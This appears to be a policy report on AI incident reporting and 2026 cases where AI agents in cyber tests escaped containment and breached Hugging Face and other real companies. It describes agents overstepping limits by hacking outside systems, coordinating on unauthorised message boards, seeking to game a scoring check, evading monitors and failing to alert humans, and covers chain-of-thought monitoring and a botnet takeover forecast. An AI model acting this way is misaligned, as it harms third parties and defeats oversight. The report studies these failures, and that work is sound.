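On the other hand, a company knows roughly how much computing power it will use before it starts training, while nobody knows exactly what the model will be able to do. A threshold based on capabilities would therefore make it hard to require reports before training. Biden had also told the Secretary of Commerce to update the thresholds regularly. The weakness is a good reason to revise the number often, but not to drop it.

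Storing the information safely may have been the harder problem. The Bureau acknowledged that the information was "extremely sensitive". A government file describing how each leading developer guards its weights would be very useful to the foreign spies those safeguards are meant to stop.

### Revocation

Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The revocation ended the instruction to collect the reports but didn't change the Defense Production Act, so a later president could order the same reports again without a new law.

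As of its spring 2025 regulatory agenda, the Bureau had apparently neither issued the proposed rule nor formally withdrawn it. The agenda still listed the rule under "Final Rule Stage", according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025), whereas agencies list withdrawn rules as "completed", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Second Trump Administration Releases First Unified Agenda, Listing Upcoming Regulations*. The listing is weak evidence that the Bureau meant to go ahead, because the same part of the agenda contains a plan to rescind another of Biden's AI rules, and the reporting proposal cited the revoked order as part of its legal authority.

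Nobody revoked the voluntary commitments of 2023, and the Trump administration later sought voluntary cooperation as well. In June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which expanded voluntary national security oversight of advanced models but, according to the Congressional Research Service, did not license them or require approval before release. That September, six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord.

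### Known lapses or a general concern

The hacker got into OpenAI months before Biden signed his order, but the intrusion is unlikely to have caused the reporting duty. OpenAI had not told any law enforcement agency, and the press first reported the intrusion more than eight months after the order. Gladstone AI's study of worried lab employees came out in March 2024, after the Bureau had sent its survey.

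Biden gave general reasons in the order. He wanted "to ensure and verify the continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI", including for national defense and the protection of critical infrastructure. In the same section, he referred to real cyberattacks by citing a national emergency over malicious cyber activity that dated from 2015, but that emergency had nothing to do with break-ins at AI developers. He used it to justify a different requirement, that US cloud providers report foreign customers who trained large models on their computers.

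In its September 2024 notice, the Bureau of Industry and Security argued that military suppliers would come to depend on AI models, that unreliable models could cause accidents, that hostile actors could disable or manipulate a model, and that foreign adversaries could steal or misuse one. All of these risks were hypothetical. The notice's four footnotes cite companies' promotional material about AI in military and security products and a survey of large AI models, and none concerns a security failure at a developer. The OpenAI intrusion and the Gladstone study were both public by then, and either would have strengthened the case for asking companies about their cybersecurity. In the Bureau's press release, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), Assistant Secretary Thea Rozman Kendler described the rule as "proactive thinking".

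The government's stated reasons may not have been its real ones. The Defense Production Act gives the president power for purposes of national defense, so the drafters would have cited national defense whatever had prompted them. Officials may also have known of attempted thefts that they could not mention in public.

The government's requests are better evidence of its motives than the reasons it gave. It asked every company above a computing threshold to describe its plans, safeguards and test results, whether or not anything had gone wrong there. That looks like a general concern about a technology with military uses, with theft as a danger to prepare for. If officials had been reacting to a company that hid a break-in, they would most likely have required companies to report break-ins by a deadline.

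## The breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, July 2026

From July 11 to 13, 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for download. Nobody at OpenAI had instructed the agents to do this. The 2023 federal reporting requirement was no longer in force and had not required incident reports, so most of what the public knows comes from the two companies and from outside researchers whom OpenAI invited in.

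### The attack and the first statements

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards it uses in its public products to measure the models' full abilities. The agents left their test environment, reached the internet and got into Hugging Face's systems. In a technical report of August 26, OpenAI wrote that the agents had run code on 41 Hugging Face servers, obtained credentials and some private data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

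*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to the public. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

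Many of the agents were working on a task that may have had no solution. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that came up on the message board. The agents looked for ways to cheat instead of giving up. OpenAI first said that they had gone to Hugging Face for the answers, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that they mainly wanted information about the scoring program. The agents assumed that this program would reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version did not check for cheating, so the agents gained nothing from the break-in.

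Hugging Face was the first to disclose the breach, publishing its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16, three days after the attack ended. The company wrote that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the entire intrusion, and that it had reported the matter to law enforcement. It said it did not yet know which model the agents ran on or whether they had reached customer data.

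OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On July 19, an alert about OpenAI's research network led its staff to the agents. On July 20, the staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the attack and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

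| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days from the start of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| May 26 | Agents in training reach the internet against OpenAI's rules. Around this time an internal team notices some of this activity. | −46 |
| June 27 | A security alert leads staff to agents in an ExploitGym test. The test continues. | −14 |
| July 5 | After another alert, staff find that agents have taken control of an internal service. | −6 |
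| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its cyber tests. | −4 |
| July 11 | The agents' attack on Hugging Face begins. | 0 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack. | 5 |
| July 19 | A third alert starts OpenAI's main investigation. | 8 |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face. | 9 |
| July 21 | OpenAI tells the public. | 10 |

OpenAI told Hugging Face about the breach the same day it understood what had happened, and told the public a day later. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) argues that state law may not have required a report. But OpenAI could hardly have stayed silent by then, because Hugging Face had an OpenAI server name in its evidence and might well have identified the company on its own.

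Hugging Face had to discover and stop the attack by itself. The alert that started OpenAI's response was about the agents' activity inside OpenAI. *OpenAI's broader review found more AI agent escape incidents*, a Reuters story published in The Indian Express, reports that OpenAI realized its role only after Hugging Face had contained the hack, contacted the FBI and gone public. OpenAI said Reuters' account contained inaccuracies but did not respond when Reuters asked what they were. The timeline OpenAI published in August puts these events in the same order.

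In its July 21 statement, OpenAI (2026) called the breach an "unprecedented cyber incident" and said its tests ran in a "highly isolated environment". It described the findings as preliminary, gave no date for the attack and mentioned no earlier warnings. Three days later, Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that neither company had published the exact date, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had dodged journalists' questions because the company was still investigating. On July 28, OpenAI added that the agents had used four accounts on four other services.

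In the four weeks before the statement, OpenAI's security staff had dealt with two alerts about agents in its cyber tests. The company couldn't be expected to have a full account within a day, but it could have mentioned those alerts.

### Three earlier warnings

The public learned the details of the warnings on August 26. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarized the technical report by saying that OpenAI had "missed and failed to act on several warning signs".

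In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. OpenAI does not say what the team did with this information.

On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert about activity inside the research network. Responders traced the activity to agents in an ExploitGym test and recognized that the agents had set up a message board. The on-call staff advised that stopping the test was unnecessary.

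On July 4, heavy traffic from the agents crashed the internal service they were using. The next day, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. The responders took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and replaced it with a rebuilt version. On July 6, OpenAI told the software's maker about the flaw involved. Cyber tests resumed on July 7, and agents were back on the internet just after midnight UTC on July 8.

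OpenAI says the leaders responsible for the July 5 response did not know about the message board or what it meant for agents to be communicating. The June 27 responders had already identified the board. More alerts would not have solved the problem, because the company had the information it needed but did not get it to the people deciding whether to restart the tests.

The June decision is easier to defend than the July one. A test of hacking ability is bound to trigger hacking alerts, and in June the responders saw activity only inside OpenAI's own network. By July 5 they knew that agents had taken over a service meant to help contain them. OpenAI fixed the flaws it had found and restarted within two days, without working out why the agents had behaved that way.

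The research model behind most of the attack was in training during the weeks when agents had the message board and unintended internet access. OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs that contributed to the model and found that the more serious kinds of unauthorized communication, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply during the run. If OpenAI had stopped the training in late May, the model might never have learned this behavior.

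In the technical report, OpenAI wrote that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". OpenAI's summary from the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), has the same sentence with "should have" in place of "could have". The summary's wording is close to an admission that the company fell short of its own standards, and a plaintiff's lawyer would quote it.

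### Isolation and monitoring

The test environment had no direct internet connection, but OpenAI concedes that this was insufficient because the agents shared internal services that had wider network access. It now says that no single control should ever count as fully robust. Under its new design, high-risk tests run in separate virtual machines behind two independent layers of network isolation. In 2024, RAND listed two independent layers of security among its SL3 measures, though these were for protecting model weights, not test environments.

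OpenAI also had a monitoring system that might have caught the agents, but it was not running on these cyber tests, in which the models had fewer safeguards and were instructed to attack software. The system checks a model's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out as it works, for signs of cheating or attempts to get around safeguards. Before July, OpenAI used it on many of its most advanced training runs and most of its internal coding agents.

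According to OpenAI, the monitoring it had in place by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents were often explicit about what they were doing. One of them wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. But OpenAI already knew about the breach when it improved its monitors to spot this kind of behavior, so the estimate is weaker evidence of how the monitors of early July would have performed, and weaker still of how today's monitors will handle an incident that looks different.

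For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If this rule had applied on June 27, the responders would have had to stop the test, because they had already confirmed that the activity was real. OpenAI is also specifying which teams must respond to these alerts and who may restart a run.

Some of OpenAI's agents wrote that the attack was unethical and declined to take part, and a few tried to obstruct it. None of them alerted a human, as Representative Greg Casar later pointed out to the company.

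### What the outside researchers could see

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to investigate and limited the dates they were to examine, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported. The three researchers worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

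OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, along with the contents of the main message board, and nine of its researchers answered questions at some length. The original plan was for two days and far fewer transcripts. When Wijk and colleagues pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back and supplied more.

The agreed questions were about the agents: which models took part, what instructions they had, how they reasoned and cooperated, and whether they hid what they did. The agreement excluded:

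- how well OpenAI's safeguards worked;
- how far the security compromise extended;
- how the behavior arose in training;
- whether the breach belonged to a wider pattern;
- how well OpenAI investigated the breach, and whether its planned fixes would work.

That list covers nearly everything readers would want to know about the company's conduct. The agreed period, June 26 to July 13, also excluded the warning in late May and the agents' later takeover of part of OpenAI's own network. It included the alerts of June 27 and July 5, but almost all the transcripts dated from July 7 or later. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication and had no mandate to check it, so the account of the three missed warnings relies on OpenAI's word. CrowdStrike, a security firm hired by OpenAI, helped validate the company's key findings, but it was working with OpenAI's lawyers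 and was not independent in the way Wijk and colleagues were.

The account may still be true, since much of it embarrasses the company and companies rarely invent evidence against themselves. The greater risk is that the company left something out, which the outside researchers had no way to notice.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report by Wijk and colleagues, who state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They also acknowledge worrying that a developer might not invite outsiders after the next incident. This worry influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, although they stand by their findings.

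Nobody could read 1,300 transcripts of that length in six days, so the researchers had AI agents do most of the reading. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The researchers caught the reading agents making errors and describing the attackers too charitably, and could not rule out that the reading agents had lied.

METR had proposed a far more ambitious investigation that would trace the misbehavior to its causes in training and assess whether the developer's remedies would address them, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR acknowledged that such an investigation could take weeks or months. It also saw a place for narrower inquiries that establish basic facts quickly, and the August investigation was one of these.

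### Calls for a government investigation

On July 30, before the public knew about the missed warnings, 15 policy and AI safety figures wrote to President Trump. They included the heads of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and the Alliance for Secure AI, as well as people from groups such as Public Citizen and the Future of Life Institute. They urged the administration to investigate, with the support of independent auditors, how the breach happened, whether existing safeguards and reporting mechanisms were adequate, and how to prevent another breach (ARI, 2026).

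The signatories also wanted rules requiring transparency about what developers' internal models can do, how companies test them and what goes wrong. They did not criticize OpenAI's openness at that point, and described the incident as "diligently reported", but they objected that the government had only a "limited view" of what frontier models could do. A government investigation could have used legal powers to examine the questions that OpenAI's agreement with METR and Redwood excluded.

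A day later, dozens of public interest groups and academics also asked Congress to investigate, in Public Citizen's *Congress Must Investigate the OpenAI–Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026). House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) requested a briefing the same day, noting that OpenAI "seemingly failed to detect and disrupt this activity in real time". The European Commission said it had held talks with OpenAI and Anthropic.

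Casar and other members of Congress then tried to get answers by letter. Their request of August 10, on the website of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), called on OpenAI to release its logs and to answer a list of questions by August 24. OpenAI replied on August 31 and referred them largely to material it or others had already published. In a second letter, dated September 2, Casar (2026) called the reply "insufficient" and criticized the narrow scope of the outside investigation. He listed questions that he considered unanswered, among them:

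- how many times OpenAI's models had gained unauthorized internet access during training or tests;
- whether monitoring systems had been disconnected during earlier tests, as some reports claimed;
- how OpenAI had rated the models under its own safety framework, and whether the required safeguards were in place before the test began;
- whether OpenAI had told law enforcement or any government agency about the breach.

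The last question needs only a short answer, and Hugging Face had already answered it for itself in its first public statement. OpenAI did not name an agency. It may still have told one, but more than seven weeks after the attack ended, members of Congress who had asked directly did not know whether it had.

### The incidents that followed

Two people familiar with OpenAI's review told Reuters on July 31 that the company had found other cases of agents escaping containment. One of them described the escapes as limited and said the agents were not thought to have left OpenAI's network.

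Three days earlier, OpenAI had said that its models had accessed a few outside accounts during other tests. Its August report says that an agent first wrote a file to an outside platform, Hugging Face, on May 26, more than six weeks before the breach. The agents had used other people's Hugging Face accounts, through access tokens that the users had accidentally exposed online. OpenAI has found no evidence that this activity was connected to the July attack.

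In September, *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* (Collins, 2026) reported that OpenAI knew its agents had taken over an outside forum and did not tell the public. This accusation was more serious than the earlier one that the company had been slow to notice. OpenAI had also not told the public about the 2023 intrusion, but this time its own agents were the intruders. OpenAI called the incident a "misalignment", meaning that the agents had acted against their developer's intentions, but this does not explain why the company stayed silent for weeks.

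On September 16, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents and introduced a new process for reporting safety issues internally, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) explains that these were the first reports under a new disclosure framework. In one incident, an agent removed an "obligation to be subservient".

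OpenAI disclosed another four incidents on October 16, involving financial, medical and government data. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company rated two of the incidents "critical", yet did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened. A regular framework for disclosure is better than statements made under pressure from a victim or a journalist. But it can only cover incidents the company has found, and OpenAI wrote the framework and can change it.

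Other evidence casts doubt on OpenAI's August report, which attributed the Hugging Face breach to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". Several researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models involved had tended to set up unauthorized message boards since at least May. By late September, OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behavior by their models, according to *AI: Frontier AI ‘Incidents’ go from a Trickle to a Flood* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter article that draws on Axios. Many of these episodes may be trivial, and the figure covers both companies, but unexpected behavior on that scale is not rare.

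### The training pauses

On July 25, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model behind most of the attack. It later paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks, on its latest models intended for release. It used the time to strengthen its research environments and moved staff to security and safety work. On August 26, its largest planned training run was still on hold. A month later, OpenAI paused training on its most capable models, the second such pause since July by Parekh's count.

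## Outside tests that reached real companies: Anthropic, Meta and Google

OpenAI itself ran the test that led to the Hugging Face breach. Models from Anthropic, Meta and Google also got into real organizations' systems in 2026, but during tests that involved the contractor Irregular. The models' test machines had an internet connection that nobody had meant to leave on, so they didn't have to defeat any barrier to get online.

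| | Anthropic | Meta | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of the breaches | From April 2026 | Not stated | May 2026 |
| Organizations entered | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Stated cause | A misunderstanding with Irregular about internet access | A misconfiguration by Irregular | The model took real websites for part of the test |
| How the developer found out | Its own review, July 23–24 | From Irregular | From Irregular, in late July |
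| Told the organizations | July 27 | Not stated | Yes, but date not stated |
| Told the public | July 30 | August 5 | September 18 |

### Irregular and its tests

Irregular runs simulations to test whether frontier models could help attackers and how well the models withstand attacks. Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo founded the Tel Aviv company in 2023, and it raised $80 million in 2025, according to Griffin and Metz in *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing*. Lahav, the chief executive, co-wrote RAND's 2024 study.

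Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company uses outside partners because they offer more varied test scenarios than it could build alone and an independent assessment of its models.

Anthropic's and Google's models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional organization's computers and retrieve secret information. Anthropic's instructions told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but set no limits on where it could look. A model given these instructions has little reason to avoid attacking a real website, because everything it can reach is supposed to be fictional.

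### Anthropic's three incidents

OpenAI's July 21 statement about Hugging Face prompted Anthropic to search the records of its cyber tests for signs that a model had reached the internet. Anthropic began the search on July 23, stopped all cyber tests that day, and had found all three incidents by July 24.

The review covered 141,006 test runs. In six of them, or about one in 23,500, a Claude model had entered a real organization's systems. Four of the six involved the same organization. All six involved Irregular's environment, and Anthropic also uses other evaluators, so the rate in Irregular's environment was probably higher.

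In the most serious incident, Irregular had invented a target company whose name happened to match a real website, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company. It obtained login details and access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. The model's written reasoning shows that it eventually recognized the system as real in all four runs, but it did not stop for that reason in any of them.

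In the second incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package to a public registry. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used login details from that machine to get further into the company's systems. The model had initially reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then concluded that it was in a simulation.

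An unreleased research model caused the third incident. It entered one company's application, worked out that the target was real and stopped.

The research model was the newest of the three, and Anthropic calls the pattern "consistent with more advanced models responding more appropriately", but warns that this was not a controlled comparison. The pattern is weak evidence for that interpretation because each model faced a different scenario, and the one that stopped had already scanned roughly 9,000 targets.

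Anthropic notified Irregular and the three organizations on Monday, July 27, and published its account three days later. By then it had reached two of the organizations, and neither had noticed anything.

Anthropic fairly contrasts its own proactive review with OpenAI's case, but evidence of the first breach had been in Anthropic's records since April, and a search found it within a day or two. The delay also matters to the victims' own investigations because companies typically keep logs for 90 days, according to TechRadar. The end of April was 88 days before Anthropic's notice, so an organization breached that month may have had few logs from the breach left to examine.

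Anthropic later reported a fourth hacking incident, after a researcher resigned over safety concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026).

### Meta's statement

Meta confirmed on August 5 that one of its models had broken into an outside company's online service. The news site The Information had reported the incident earlier that day, so it is unclear whether Meta would have announced it without that report.

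In a short statement, Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, said Irregular had told it about the breach, and promised "a full retrospective once we have all the facts", according to Anews' *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test* (2026). Meta did not name the model or the victim in the statement. Griffin and Metz identify the model as Muse Spark 1.1, which Meta had recently released.

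Meta acknowledged that the model had exploited a security flaw. Hindustan Times' *Meta says its AI model hacked another company during security testing* reports that, according to The Information's sources, the model also changed the victim's internal environment. If the sources are right, Meta left out what the victim would most need to know when repairing its systems.

### Google's silence

A fictional target in Gemini's testing also shared its name with a real company. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* reports that Gemini guessed a password to get into the real company's service. In two other runs, it searched the web for the company's name, found login details that belonged to other companies, and used them. Google confirmed the breaches on September 18, after The Wall Street Journal asked about them.

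Google had decided that it didn't need to tell the public. According to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, Google's reasons were that the hacks had caused no harm and the model had stopped each time it detected that it was in a real service, so the company did not consider this misalignment. The Tribune's *Google’s Gemini breaks out of test environment to hack three external firms* reports that Google also compared the episode to a bug bounty program, in which a company pays outsiders to find and report flaws in its systems.

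The comparison with bug bounties is poor because a company that offers a bounty invites people to look for flaws and sets the rules. These three companies had done neither. Google has a stronger argument on harm, since Gemini reportedly took no information from the systems it entered (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*), whereas Opus 4.7 carried on and reached real data. But the claim that Gemini stopped comes from Google, and it describes the model's behavior rather than the company's controls. Google learned of the intrusions only when Irregular told it.

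Google told the three companies and federal authorities about the matter but kept it from the public.

### Two months or four

Published accounts differ on how long Google delayed. TechRadar says Google took "roughly four months" to confirm the breach. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, say it waited "nearly two months" to tell the public. The headline of TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) adds that Google "kept it quiet for months".

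The first two figures are both roughly right because they start from different dates. TechRadar counts from the breach in May, and the shorter figure fits a count from the day Google learned of it. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) dates that to the end of July. Google probably learned no earlier than July 27, when Anthropic notified Irregular, because Anthropic says neither company knew about the open connection before the review. September 18 is 53 days after July 27 and 49 days after July 31.

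Google therefore knew about the breaches for about seven weeks before disclosing them publicly. It had failed to detect them for the two to three months before that, and Irregular shares responsibility for that failure. Google has not said when it told the three companies, so neither figure shows how long they waited to find out, which was the delay that mattered most to them.

Irregular said it notified all the relevant developers in late July, according to Business Standard's *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known autonomous breakout by Google's AI* (2026). If so, Meta and Google heard about the same flaw at about the same time. Meta confirmed its breach within about two weeks, and Google took seven weeks. Google did not cite a longer investigation as its reason, although it might have needed one. It had judged that the public did not need to know. Fischer and Presta write that no US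 federal law clearly requires companies to report such breakouts.

*AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) argued in August, before Google's case became public, that people knew of these failures only because the companies had chosen to disclose them. Google's case is worse, because the company chose not to disclose it and a newspaper found out. It supports the paper's larger complaint that no independent institution would have discovered the incidents or required their disclosure. Irregular was a separate company from the developers, but it was also their contractor, and it reported the incidents to its clients and the affected organizations.

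### Developer or contractor

The companies describe the same fault differently. Anthropic calls it a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular, while Meta calls it "a misconfiguration by Irregular". Irregular says it has fixed "all known issues on our end", which concedes some of the fault. It also insists that the Meta case "did not involve a sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action". That is a fair description of how the model got online, but the model then entered a company's systems.

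Irregular built the environment, so it was primarily responsible for the open connection. But the developer supplies the model and decides which safeguards to switch off. Anthropic ran these tests without the misuse filters and monitoring it adds to its public products, because it wanted to measure what the models could do. It also wrote the instructions that wrongly said there was no internet access. Anthropic acknowledges that both companies could have checked the connections before the tests, watched the logs during them, or read the records more thoroughly afterwards. It says it is approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone".

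That seems the right approach for the other developers too. Checking whether a test machine can reach an outside website takes a few minutes, and a developer can ask for proof that this was done, and of what it showed, before handing over a model it expects to be good at hacking. In Meta's and Google's defence, companies usually hire specialists because they are supposed to know how to run the test safely, though that excuse is weaker now than it was before July 2026.

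The law doesn't clearly settle who is responsible. In US tort law, a company that hires an independent contractor is generally not liable for the contractor's negligence, although there are exceptions and the company remains liable for its own. The main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, is a poor fit because it requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorization, and neither Irregular nor its clients appear to have intended any of these intrusions. Fischer and Presta conclude that when an AI system acts by itself, there is no clear responsible party.

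OpenAI's models hacked the website of an unidentified institution during the same Irregular evaluation that produced Anthropic's breaches, a person familiar with the matter told Griffin and Metz. Because four leading developers used the same contractor, one faulty setup affected them all. It also meant that Irregular could warn all four at once when the fault came to light.

### Counting incidents

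After Anthropic's disclosure, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned clients in *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* that two disclosures in nine days "do not establish an industry pattern". The later disclosures by Meta and Google make a pattern look more likely, but all three cases came from Irregular's setup, so they are not independent evidence.

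Anthropic, Meta and Google reported seven breached organizations between them, but that total may count one company twice. Anthropic and Google both described a fictional company that shared its name with a real one, so Irregular may have used the same scenario for both.

Broader tallies depend even more on who is counting. TechRadar counted roughly 30 disclosed accounts, which readers can check against the developers' own publications. The security vendor's estimate of more than 80 incidents can't be checked this way because the article doesn't list the cases behind it.

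*Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article of September 26 that relies on unnamed sources, reports tens of thousands of episodes at OpenAI and Anthropic. They are "security incidents" in the headline, but the article's definition is looser and covers any episode in which a model "took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic".

The total includes episodes in which a model escaped a sandbox or hijacked a website, but also ones in which it set up a message board or tried to get around a monitor. It also includes failed attempts and some episodes from tests that resemble red-teaming. A failed attempt to get past a filter during a test counts the same as breaking into a stranger's database. Most of the episodes are not known to have caused any harm outside the companies.

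The total is also large because the companies run many tests. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs in one set of experiments, where escaping was the only way to solve the task. At that rate, it would take about 667,000 runs to produce 10,000 attempts. Mills reports that Anthropic and other companies conduct hundreds of thousands of runs or more, and escape attempts are only one of the behaviors counted. Tens of thousands of episodes could therefore include very few breaches. Anthropic's July review found breaches in six of 141,006 runs.

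"Not known to have caused harm" is a weak assurance while the investigations continue. The two organizations Anthropic reached in July had not known about their breaches.

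## Staff warnings, executives' admissions and the charge of negligence

The companies publicly blamed unexpected behavior, misunderstandings and misconfigured test machines. Such explanations are less convincing when someone has already pointed out the problem. OpenAI's security staff had dealt with two alerts before the attack on Hugging Face, and employees also raised concerns about testing with the company's leaders.

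### Emails to OpenAI's executives

On September 29, 2026, The New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives to warn about monitoring during tests, and were told in reply that testing had to go ahead on schedule. The newspaper also reported that outside researchers had told OpenAI about flaws in its systems.

The staff warnings of 2023 and 2024 were mostly about spies and secrecy, whereas these emails were about whether OpenAI could see what its own models were doing. In August, the company acknowledged that its system for reading models' reasoning had not covered the cyber tests, which more or less concedes that it could not see enough.

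Keeping to a schedule is a weak reason to run hacking tests without proper monitoring, although executives can't delay a test every time someone is worried, and it is easier in hindsight to pick out the warnings that came true. In a lawsuit, a lot would depend on the date and wording of the emails. An email sent before July 11 that named the missing monitor would show that executives knew about a specific gap, while a general complaint about thin monitoring would be much weaker evidence.

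Staff had also known for weeks that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that the hijacking closely resembled the events leading up to the Hugging Face attack, and that OpenAI confirmed it only after Reuters reported it. The staff's knowledge is weak evidence that the company should have foreseen the July attack, because "weeks" before early September may only go back to August.

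Two days after Nolan's article, Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the agents' campaign to evade safeguards was "more sprawling and significant" than the company had disclosed. He was also troubled by reports that OpenAI had restricted independent auditing, and that changes to its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, had made it harder to audit and more prone to deception. The terms OpenAI set for METR and Redwood support his complaint about auditing. The claim about Astra, if true, may be more serious, because OpenAI's improved monitoring relies on reading what a model writes as it reasons.

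### What the chief executives conceded about security

Altman told Fortune that no lab, including OpenAI, had "solved alignment", according to Veja's *As fortes declarações de Sam Altman, da OpenAI, sobre regulamentação para IA*. He also said that the Hugging Face breach had led to the biggest change of direction in OpenAI's safeguards. In a Vanity Fair interview published on October 5, he acknowledged that the company had judged its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, too risky to release as planned, according to Spider's Web's *Szef OpenAI mówi o sobie jak o zbawcy ludzkości* (2026).

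In his September 12 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), warned against treating the Hugging Face breach as one company's failure. He wrote that "similar, though less severe" incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, and that every frontier developer should act as if the breach had happened to it.

Neither man quite admitted that his company had been careless. Altman's remark is about an unsolved research problem, and nobody can fairly blame a single company for failing to solve it. But his admission makes weak containment harder to excuse, because a developer that knows it can't rely on its models to behave has more reason to check that the test environment is closed. Amodei conceded more about security, although he also ranked Anthropic's incidents below its main rival's.

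### What they said about the pace of AI progress

Amodei devoted most of his essay to the speed of AI development and gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was that a swarm more capable than the one in July, but no better behaved, could do catastrophic damage. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

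That forecast goes far beyond anything the July agents did, and the essay gives no calculation for it. Hugging Face contained the attack within days, without advance warning. But the argument for more time doesn't depend on the forecast. Amodei says a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to act as coherent agents and researchers could learn little from them about how agents go wrong. Now researchers can study the real problem, and he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

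Altman replied, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has also called for caution. Elon Musk endorsed the essay too, but said research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding capabilities would not have protected Hugging Face, because most of the agents that attacked it ran on a model OpenAI never meant to release.

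In November 2026, Amodei called a complete pause infeasible and undesirable in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, and proposed legislation that would include speed limits on AI systems improving themselves. The blogger Zvi objected in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei has to assume good operations and moderate caution will make the risks acceptable. Zvi considers even Anthropic's standard "woefully inadequate".

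A slower pace alone would not have closed the open internet connection in Irregular's tests, but it might have helped at OpenAI, where the response to a warning about monitoring was to cite the schedule.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei's offer of embedded evaluators is more directly about security. Each developer would give a team of outsiders ongoing access much like an employee's. The team would check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine both its training methods and its finished models. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals. Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

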